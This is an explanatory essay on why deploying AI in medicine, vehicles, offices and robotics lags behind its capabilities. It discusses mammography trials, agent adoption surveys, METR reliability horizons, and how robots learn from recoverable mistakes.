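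Only some of these causes support the explanation. Insurers and regulators are cautious because a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm, and weak results at new hospitals matter more for the same reason. But Medicare's payment rule would slow the adoption of even a program that never made a mistake, and the time radiologists spend with other doctors is unrelated to the harm errors cause.

### When mammography software spread too fast

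One dangerous use that did spread quickly was in mammography, the X-ray examination of breasts for cancer. In 1998 the FDA approved early software that marks suspicious spots on the images. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it, and by 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of American mammograms.

The software was a disappointment. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. Those seven did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. Many apparently assumed that a film without marks was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

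So hospitals adopted the software even though it might cause a missed cancer. But a radiologist still read every film and remained liable, so the buyers may have expected the software's mistakes to have minor consequences. The risk of serious errors seems to delay giving a machine responsibility more than it delays using one as an assistant. Lane-keeping systems have likewise spread much faster than driverless taxis.

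### The MASAI trial

Much better evidence about current software comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the main result of the MASAI trial, run within the national screening programme, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or screening with AI.

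In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The researchers then waited to see which women developed an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next is due.

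| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The improvement in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but the fall in interval cancers could easily be. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Newspapers reported this as 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and they narrowly succeeded.

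Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading, or roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, and the lead researcher says adoption takes little more than connecting the program to existing computer systems.

This success is compatible with the explanation, because the AI never cleared a woman on its own. A radiologist looked at every case, and the AI decided only whether a second one would. Hospitals could therefore drop one of the two readers from a case without making the software responsible for the result.

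Newer systems may be ready to do more. Mosaic used 237,905 past examinations to test models that draft whole reports, and says that in preliminary data serious errors were no more common in the drafts than in the radiologists' original reports. These are the company's own figures for an investigational product, and radiologists edit and sign every draft. In November 2026 Sectra (2026), a Swedish medical software company, announced a demonstration of chest X-ray software that works autonomously, but it was still "planning" to seek FDA clearance for selected applications. If such results hold up, Hinton will have roughly predicted what AI could do in ten years but badly overestimated how much hospitals would let it do.

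### Chatbots and agents

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI. That is about one person in seven worldwide, and twelve times as many as it had a year after its release. Waymo's driverless service is two years older but has a tiny fraction as many users. Someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can often notice it and ask again, losing only a minute.

But chatbots and cars differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the consequences of errors matter. A comparison within medicine is fairer. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that they used it most often to summarise research and write clinical notes. Doctors can check and correct both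 before a patient is harmed. The profession has been slow to let AI make diagnoses, but it accepted AI for paperwork in about three years.

Companies have been slower to deploy agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. An agent may send an email or change a database before anyone has checked its work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Of these, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots, meaning they had moved beyond pilots, and about 20% said the same of agents. No more than 12% reported scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing. Among large companies, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%.

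The share of respondents who attributed any operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before. In 2025, 32% predicted that AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. The share predicting a reduction within the next year then rose to 39%. This resembles how the car executives missed one deadline and set another just as ambitious, although a company can deploy AI without cutting jobs.

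The slow progress of office agents doesn't fit the explanation well, because their mistakes can be expensive but rarely kill anyone. A fifth of the survey's respondents said that operating costs were limiting their use of AI. Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the survey, thinks the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. People can try a tool quickly when its errors do little harm, but a company may still need years to reorganise its work around it.

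### Half the time and four times in five

Agents also look more capable when we accept more failures. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a software task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimated this at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes.

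That gap, a factor of almost 11, was unusually wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, the horizons were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, a factor of five. Models have improved greatly since then, and by May 2026 METR considered its tasks too short to measure the best models reliably. But the gap gives a rough idea of how long a company might have to wait between an impressive result and a dependable one.

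METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with success falling as the logarithm of task length rises. The table shows how long it would take to reach each success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes if the horizons keep doubling and the curve keeps the shape it has for Opus 4.5.

| Success rate | Opus 4.5's horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
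|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0 | None | None |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 3.4 | 14 months | 2 years |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 7 seconds | 11.3 | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

METR estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. The last row goes far beyond what METR measured, and a new training method could change the shape of the curve. On this curve, each additional nine of reliability takes about the same time, which agrees with Karpathy's rule.

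### Forecasts of ability that came out too late

People who predict what AI will be able to do have often been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with good track records, wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its survey was substantially underestimating progress.

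The researchers Katja Grace surveyed in 2016 gave median dates of 2026 for AI that could write a good high-school history essay and 2027 for AI that could drive a truck better than a person. Chatbots could write such essays by about 2023, about three years earlier than predicted, but the truck driving may well come later than 2027.

The same forecaster can therefore be too pessimistic about ability and too optimistic about deployment. Researchers can give a model a thousand test questions in an afternoon, and a wrong answer has no consequences for them. They can publish the result as soon as the average score is good. A hospital or taxi company needs to know how often the system fails in its own conditions, how bad the failures are and who will pay for them. Someone who sees a model reach a benchmark score years earlier than predicted may then expect everything else sooner too, including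 deployments whose dates depend mostly on these questions about failure and liability.

### Could AI speed up its own deployment?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity and computers did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up adoption, which depends on how fast organisations and laws can change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

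Their best argument is that greater intelligence can't remove some of the delays. The MASAI researchers enrolled their first women in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026. They spent much of that time waiting for cancers to appear. A more intelligent program would have found more of them at screening, but it couldn't have made the others grow faster. Waymo's death rate will likewise stay uncertain until its cars have driven hundreds of millions more miles.

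Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects much faster change. In *Situational Awareness* (2024) he accepts that companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit current AI into their business. But he predicts a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could join a company as a new employee does, by reading its documents and using its existing software. Most of that work would then be unnecessary. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, goes further and describes AI systems designing robots and organising the factories that build them.

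The strongest point on this side is that deployment is largely skilled work, and AI can do a growing part of it. This work includes writing simulators, adjusting the model for each hospital and preparing documents for regulators. Electricity couldn't design the factories that used it, so its history may be a poor reference class for AI. There are already signs of AI doing such work in software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

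How much time AI saves will depend on the cause of the delay. If a hospital is waiting for engineers to adapt a model, better AI could cut months to days. If it is waiting for patients' results, or for an insurer or Medicare to change its rules, the saving will be much smaller. Some waits are shorter than they look. Swedish regions, for example, began adopting AI screening soon after a trial whose early results were already good. But the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments until October on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, years after doctors had started using chatbots. For machines that can kill people, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the stronger one so far. Aschenbrenner's remote worker would be a more serious challenge to it in offices, where a company can let an AI try something and quickly undo it.

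## The argument that robots can learn from mistakes cars cannot afford

Some physical work also lets a machine correct its mistakes. A robot that folds a shirt badly can shake it out and start again. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this could bring robots into ordinary use faster than self-driving cars.

In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025), Patel asked Sergey Levine why robots wouldn't repeat the history of cars, with perhaps another ten years of waiting after a good demonstration.

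Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for controlling robots, so he gains if investors and engineers believe him. He gave a median estimate of about five years until a robot could run a household by itself. His reasons for that estimate are easier to test than the estimate itself.

### Levine's reasons

Another of Levine's reasons, separate from learning from mistakes, is that machine perception has improved. In 2009, when Google started its car project, engineers could tune perception to work well in a demonstration, but it often failed in new places. By 2025 it was far more reliable. This helps cars as much as robots, and Levine calls it only an argument for "2025 being a better year than 2009". It suggests that any machine that needs to see may take less time to deploy if development starts now than if it had started in 2009.

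His case for a difference between robots and cars makes four claims:

- Robots can correct many of their mistakes at small cost, and then learn to avoid them.
- The mistakes are easy to see, so the robot or a person nearby can tell what to correct.
- A robot can start with a narrow job, beside people who help it.
- General AI models have enough common sense to predict some dangers, so the robot needn't learn about them by trying.

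Levine says that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem" than driving, and that some of it is safety-critical. But he argues that robots can start with a small but useful job and take on more as they improve.

Robots can correct some mistakes without specific training. Levine told Patel about a laundry robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts. When the second shirt got in the way, the robot put it back in the bin. Nobody had set out to record examples of this, and the robot did it again whenever Levine's team repeated the situation.

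*FoRe* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many failures a robot can recover from. In the experiment, a robot arm with a suction gripper moved objects and stacked things like steel plates and cardboard panels. Adding a system that recovers from failed grasps raised the success rate of one of Physical Intelligence's models from 48.3% to 70.0%, and that of another from 26.7% to 51.7%. If recovery explains the whole gain, it rescued 42% of the first model's failures and 34% of the second's. But this kind of recovery isn't learning, because the robot may make the same mistake the next time it does the task.

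Cars make recoverable mistakes too. A car that takes a wrong turn or stops for an empty bag loses a minute or two, and its developer can learn from the recording. But a developer can't let a car learn to avoid pedestrians by hitting them. Levine's contrast between robots and cars holds for the dangerous mistakes, which have also delayed driverless cars the most.

The claim that a robot's mistakes are easy to see distinguishes robots from chatbots better than from cars, because anyone can see a crashed car too. Patel objected that millions of people already use chatbots, yet the companies' models haven't obviously learned to do every job from all that use. Levine replied that this kind of learning was close, and that companies already study how their models behave and adjust them. He added that someone who gets a wrong answer may never find out, whereas anyone can see a badly folded shirt.

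Some robot mistakes are also hard to notice. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, May 2026), Levine described a robot that was washing plates when it dropped a clean one on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. The robot's cameras may have captured the whole accident, but it didn't treat the plate as dirty. A person who opened the cupboard later would probably have seen nothing wrong.

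This example also weakens the claim about common sense. Levine argues that a modern model can look at a slippery-floor sign and predict what will happen to someone who walks there, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. That is real progress, but knowing that a dropped plate is dirty takes no more common sense than reading the sign, and any improvement in common sense will also help cars.

People can supervise a robot more easily than a car while it learns. Levine says that nobody would send a teenager out to learn driving alone, but many parents would let a child wash dishes unsupervised. Companies also taught cars with a person present, but a safety driver has to watch one car all the time, because looking away for a few seconds can be fatal. Someone working near a dishwashing robot can do something else until it needs help.

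That person can also teach the robot in more than one way. A spoken correction may be enough if the robot makes a poor decision, such as putting a plate in the dishwasher rather than on the rack, but if its movements are wrong, someone has to take control and demonstrate the right ones.

By May 2026 Physical Intelligence had tried narrow jobs outside the laboratory. One of its robots assembled boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, and another made coffee for the company's staff. Levine told Heater that these were experiments rather than serious commercial efforts. He also said that after a few hours a model has little left to learn from some repetitive jobs. The best jobs for learning are ones that a robot does fairly well but in which unexpected things still happen. So robots may learn least from the narrow jobs that are easiest to sell.

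### How reliable a machine has to be

A simple calculation shows why the cost of mistakes matters so much. Let V be the value of a success, C the cost of a failure, and p the chance that an attempt succeeds. The average gain from an attempt is then pV − (1 − p)C. This is above zero when:

p > C/(V + C)

If washing a dish is worth $1 and breaking it costs $5, a robot needs to succeed about 83% of the time to break even. If each mile a car drives is worth $1 and we value a death at $13 million, driving is worthwhile only if the car kills someone less than once every 13 million miles. American drivers easily meet this standard, with about one death per 100 million miles.

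The dishwashing robot needs less than one nine of reliability, while the car needs slightly more than seven. If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Andrej Karpathy suggests, the car needs about nine times as much work. This comparison is loose because it treats a dish as equivalent to a mile.

The required success rate rises quickly if even a few failures are expensive:

| Job | Value of a success | Average cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
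|---|---|---|---|
| Washing a cheap dish | $1 | $5 | 83% |
| Washing an expensive dish | $1 | $50 | 98% |
| Washing a cheap dish, when one failure in 10,000 also injures someone at a cost of $1 million | $1 | $105 | 99.1% |
| Driving a mile, when a failure is a death | $1 | $13 million | 99.999992% |

The third row shows that a household robot's typical mistake can be a misleading guide to how reliable it must be. This robot breaks the same cheap dishes as the one in the first row, but rare injuries add $100 to the average cost of a failure, so it must fail about eighteen times less often.

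The formula also compares using the robot with leaving the dish unwashed. At an 83% success rate, the robot would break one dish in six, and most people would rather wash the dishes themselves. If washing a dish yourself is worth 70 cents, after allowing for your time and the occasional breakage, the robot has to succeed 95% of the time to be the better choice.

A robot can complete more tasks if it can retry after a failure. Suppose it handles a dish correctly on 70% of attempts, fumbles it harmlessly on 28% and breaks it on 2%. If it tries again after every fumble, it eventually washes 97% of the dishes. A robot that seems too unreliable based on its first attempts can therefore still be worth using, as long as most of its failures are harmless and it detects them.

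Learning can lower the required success rate further. If a fleet of robots learns something worth $2 from a broken dish, the net cost of the failure is $3, and a 75% success rate is enough. Levine's argument depends on this benefit, which the basic formula leaves out.

The argument also leaves out who bears the loss. The owner of a dishwashing robot gets the clean dishes and pays for the broken ones, but a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi is harmed without benefiting from the ride. If the taxi company had to pay only $1 million of the $13 million, it could profit from cars that killed someone every million miles, thirteen times as often as the formula allows. Liability law and safety regulation exist partly to prevent this. A robot that works around visitors, children or other people's employees raises the same problem.

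### How a robot learns from its own attempts

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such a model usually starts by learning to imitate recordings of people controlling a robot directly (teleoperation). But imitation alone can't make a robot better than its demonstrators, and small errors build up over a long task.

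Reinforcement learning can go further. The system tries actions, and a training program adjusts it towards those that score well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this with a model that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations:

1. Trial. The robots attempt the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert watching.
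2. Correction. If a robot goes wrong, the expert can take control and show it how to avoid the mistake or recover from it.
3. Scoring. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The program deducts a point for every step that passes and many points for a failure, so quick successes score best.
4. Finding the useful movements. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. The program uses these predictions to label movements as good or bad.
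5. Retraining. The robot's model learns from all the attempts, including the failures, along with these labels. Movements that the expert demonstrated always count as good.
6. Redeployment. The robots run the new model, which now gets an instruction to produce good movements, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step is necessary because a single mark at the end doesn't show which of thousands of movements caused the result. Suppose the second network predicts that a robot needs another 100 steps to fold a shirt. Fifty steps later, it predicts that only 20 remain. Those movements were good because the robot should have had 50 steps left, so they saved 30. If a sleeve slips instead and the prediction rises to 120, the movements were bad because they lost 70 steps.

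Expert corrections and solo practice improve different things. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for large mistakes, but an expert who takes over interrupts the robot, and even experts don't do it consistently. Corrections also do little to make a robot faster. Solo practice makes it faster when the robot is penalized for every step it takes.

### From 580,000 grasps to a few hundred attempts

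The idea of letting robots learn from their mistakes is older than Physical Intelligence. Between 2016 and 2018, Levine and colleagues at Google had robot arms learn to grasp objects by trial and error. Their QT-Opt system learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The robots learned largely from scratch, and grasping is a short, simple task compared with folding laundry.

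Amin and colleagues needed far fewer attempts, because their model had already learned a lot about objects and movement. Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Assembling cardboard boxes also took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. The table compares the models' speed before and after this training.

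| Task | Time limit | Success rate after practice | Change in successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Over 90% | Up by half |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Folding and labelling a box | 600 seconds | About 90% for each step | Doubled |

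Practice roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and varied laundry, and one espresso robot worked for 13 hours straight. But progress wasn't steady, since the robots assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of practice than before it. Most of the failures with boxes were due to the robot running out of time, which supports Levine's claim that many manipulation failures do little damage.

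Practice can also remove a specific mistake. The model often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a certain position. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This took no extra demonstrations or corrections, but the test used a single orange shirt that always started in the same position.

Physical Intelligence reported these results about its own technology. People also judged every attempt and put the objects back, so the robots practised alone only in a limited sense.

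### Faster practice and larger fleets in 2026

Later experiments shortened the practice robots needed. In *RL Token* (April 2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues left Physical Intelligence's large model unchanged and trained two small networks, which can learn from much less practice, to adjust its movements. On a difficult screw-insertion task, success rose from 20% to 65%. Across four tasks, which also included fastening zip ties and plugging in cables, a few minutes to a few hours of practice made the robots up to three times faster at the hardest part. Xu and colleagues also note that every failed attempt takes effort and wears out the robot, even when nothing breaks.

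Outside groups have reported even higher success rates. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots to train a single model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and making cocktails. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, and practice typically took a few hours. The team came from the robot maker AgiBot, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Columbia University.

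The largest of these experiments, reported in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026), used up to 96 robots. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, tested each finished model 120 times on two robots not used in training.

| Task | Robots that practised | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
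| Putting flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger, then unplugging and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Screwing two screws into a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The robots' success rate was also, on average, 16.7 percentage points higher than that of people teleoperating the same kind of robot. That doesn't mean the robots were better than people using their own hands.

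Much of the improvement came from human teaching, before the robots practiced on their own. After learning from demonstrations alone, the models succeeded 36.3% of the time on average. Human corrections raised that to 81.0%, and the robots' own practice raised it to 97.3%. Practice removed 86% of the remaining failures, but it started from models that were already fairly good.

The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day. If their failure rate fell steadily from 21% to 2%, they failed about 1,100 times that day. These failures are the best evidence for Levine's main claim. A fleet of cars couldn't learn by crashing 1,100 times in a day, but when a robot fails to pack a phone, someone usually just has to empty the box and start again.

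Yu and colleagues also found that their robots could learn from failures, even though they copied movements only from successful attempts. When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of images from just before the end, found similar moments in successful attempts, and trained the model on those more often. With 16 robots, this raised success at packing phones from 79.2% to 86.7%. Training equally on all successful movements, without using the failures, lowered success from 79.2% to 64.2%.

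More robots generally helped because they supplied more examples. With only eight robots, practice lowered the success rate on both the stool and the phone-packing tasks. A company that starts with a few robots in a narrow job, as Levine recommends, may therefore collect too little experience to improve them this way.

Yu and colleagues also ran their own version of the method Amin and colleagues had used. It raised average success over the five tasks from 81.0% to about 86%, which is a smaller gain than Yu and colleagues got with their own method but still some independent support for the earlier one. On phone packing it scored 75.0%, slightly below the starting 79.2%, but the difference is only five successes in 120 and could easily be chance. They ran just one round of practice, and Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robots also slowed down after one round before improving in the second.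 AgiBot has a commercial interest in its own results, so this isn't a neutral comparison of the methods.

This practice still takes a lot of human work. In the 96-robot experiment, people marked the attempts and reset the objects. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a way to reduce that work. After each attempt, an AI model judges from the scene whether the robot succeeded. It then chooses the next task from those now possible, favouring ones the robot has recently done badly. A robot that has just moved a cup can practise something else with the cup where it is, instead of waiting for someone to put it back.

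People who judged the results separately found that success across eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one run the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and nobody had to score them for training. People still had to restore the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. One person in a laboratory could probably look after several such robots, but few families would want to help one that often.

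## Where trial and error falls short for robots

A robot can learn by trial and error if it can sense what went wrong, try again many times and fail without hurting anyone. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 in which robots packed phones and folded shirts met these conditions. Many jobs in homes and factories don't, so some roboticists expect a much longer wait than Levine does.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticised plans by Tesla and the start-up Figure to teach humanoid (human-shaped) robots manual skills from videos of people at work.

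He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots, but argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs split sound into frequency bands, using methods developed for telephone networks. Image programs arrange pixels in a grid and look for the same patterns throughout it. Language models split text into words and parts of words. Nobody has comparable technology for recording touch, storing it and playing it back, so a video of someone's hands leaves out much of the information that person was using.

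A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks also describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

The videos show how much she relies on touch, but she had used it all her life and had no time to learn to do without it. One reader of the essay pointed out that a robot that never had touch might learn to use other signals. Another mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Without touch, for example, nobody can reach into the inside pocket of a bag, recognise an unseen object and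 pull it out.

Newer results show that cameras can do more than his argument suggests. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with human-like hands partly on videos of people. They tested it on tasks such as sliding one card off a stack, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The robot had three cameras and data on its joint positions. Training on the videos raised its average success rate by 54% over a version trained without them. But each trained model got only 10 to 16 attempts per task, and everything it handled was on a table in front of it.

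Other researchers are adding touch. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes a way to train a robot hand with touch sensors in its fingers. The hand's controller learns in simulation to grip with a chosen force and to turn an object in its grasp, then runs on real hardware with no further training. This supports Brooks's view that touch matters, but also suggests that engineers can generate some touch data without recording people.

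The objection applies much more to some jobs than to others. Brooks himself quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who notes that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch grip, a precision of one to three centimetres and no sense of touch.

### The data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025) asks how long it will take to collect enough data to train robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data. Robot data has to combine video with the exact motor commands, which the internet doesn't supply.

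If companies collected one year of data per year, closing the gap would take 100,000 years, but they can collect data faster as they buy more robots. Going from one year of data to 100,000 requires about 17 doublings, which would take 17 years if the amount of data doubled annually and a little over eight if it doubled every six months.

Generalist, which makes AI models for robots, already claims far more than a year of data. It said in April 2026 that it had trained on over half a million hours of recordings, or about 57 years. These came from people wearing cheap recording devices, so they aren't equivalent to robot data. Even if they were, Goldberg's gap would still be about 1,750 to 1.

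We also don't know that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount, and models with lower error did better on real robots. This makes progress more predictable, but each further gain takes more data than the last. Repeating the improvement they got between 1,000 and 20,000 hours would take 400,000 hours of video in total.

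Human video doesn't replace robot data entirely. The best version of the model also learned from 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes, and then from between 20 and 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task. Still, video can be a very efficient supplement. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot learning to serve bread reached 95% success from 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65% from 30 minutes of teleoperation. The human recordings had smoother motion, less idle time and more variety.

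Goldberg had thought video too imprecise to learn from, because computers struggle to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat images. He was discussing ordinary internet videos, and YouTube has about 35,000 years of them. The 2026 experiments used recordings from cameras that people wore, showing the wearer's point of view. These recordings are easier to learn from, but someone has to make them.

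He is also sceptical of simulation. It works well for robots that fly or walk, but grasping depends on tiny changes in friction and shape, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Engineers try to solve this by randomly varying the simulator's settings, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions that includes the real ones. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compares the plain version of this method with one in which a large pretrained AI model guides the variation.

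| Task | How the settings vary | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | At random | 93.2% | 71.5% |
| Picking up and placing an object | Guided by an AI model | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Turning an object in the hand | At random | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Turning an object in the hand | Guided by an AI model | 81.4% | 71.2% |

The guided method averaged 78.2% on real robots across six tasks without any real-world demonstrations. The gap between simulation and reality has narrowed a lot but is still larger for the task with more complicated contact, which fits Goldberg's explanation.

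Roboticists disagree about how much they can achieve with data alone. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate on the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, but for now he recommends combining machine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can start doing useful work and collect data at the same time. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots built this way.

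### Practice at physical speed

A chatbot company can run thousands of attempts at once on its computers, but a real robot has to carry out each attempt in real time. The 96 phone-packing robots each made about 100 attempts in a working day. The rule of three gives the time a fleet would need, at that pace and with no failures, to show that its failure rate is below a chosen level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed | Time with 96 robots | Time with 10,000 robots |
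|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | Under an hour of work |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 84 years | 10 months |

Physical speed is therefore a small obstacle to reducing ordinary mistakes. It matters much more for rare, dangerous ones, as it does for cars.

Resetting the objects after each attempt adds time. If a reset takes half as long as the attempt, the robot spends a third of its day waiting. Some jobs avoid this problem, such as work on a parcel line, where the next parcel arrives whatever happened to the last one. A household provides far less practice, since a family may fill the dishwasher only once a day. A company would need robots in many homes to collect experience quickly.

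### Reliability over many steps

Household work also involves long sequences of actions. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p and can't repair its errors, it completes a job of n steps with probability pⁿ. It finishes a 20-step job 82% of the time if p is 99%, and 98% of the time if p is 99.9%. A robot can therefore need very high reliability at each step even if none of its mistakes does much harm.

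If the robot notices and repairs a share q of its failed steps, the chance that a step ends in success rises from p to p + (1 − p)q. The table gives the chance of finishing a 20-step job.

| Success per step before repairs | No repairs | Half of failures repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

Repairing nine out of ten failures adds exactly one nine of reliability, which would shorten development by years if each nine takes years to achieve. Current robots probably repair a smaller share. In the *FoRe* experiment, the recovery system repaired roughly 40% of failures, which would raise the success rate of the 20-step job from 82% to 89%.

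A robot can't recover from a mistake that it doesn't notice or can't undo. Levine's robot didn't notice that the plate it had dropped was dirty, and no robot can mend a broken glass. If one in five failures is like these, q can't exceed 80%, however many times the robot retries.

Generalist claims 99% success on several complete tasks, including folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuum cleaners. It also shows robots folding 200 boxes and 86 T-shirts in a row without help. A robot with exactly 99% success would fold 200 boxes in a row only about 13% of the time, so the robot may be more reliable than that, or Generalist may have shown one of its better runs. The T-shirts are weaker evidence, because 86 successes establish only that the failure rate is below about 3.5%. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks fall short of 99% and that some jobs need a higher success rate than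 that.

Levine told Patel that he wants people to be able to give a robot standing instructions, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, and leave it to work for six months or a year. If this took 200 steps a day, a robot that succeeded at 99.9% of steps would fail about 36 times in six months. If it repaired nine in ten of those failures, three or four would remain. A family might accept those if they were as minor as a few creased shirts.

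Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, gives a rule that a robot technology needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9%, and ten more for each further nine. That is four to six times slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla's cars. Generalist reports that its success rate at packing phones rose from 62% to 99% between its models of November 2025 and April 2026, which is more than one nine in five months. This suggests that the early nines now come faster than they did for most of Brooks's career, but it doesn't refute his rule, because he is talking about cheap products whose limits engineers understand, and Generalist measured its own robots on tasks it had chosen.

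### Falls, knives and frail people

Trying again can't undo some mistakes, such as a robot injuring someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Most humanoids balance by using powerful motors to correct each wobble. If one falls anyway, its metal legs can swing quickly and badly injure anyone nearby.

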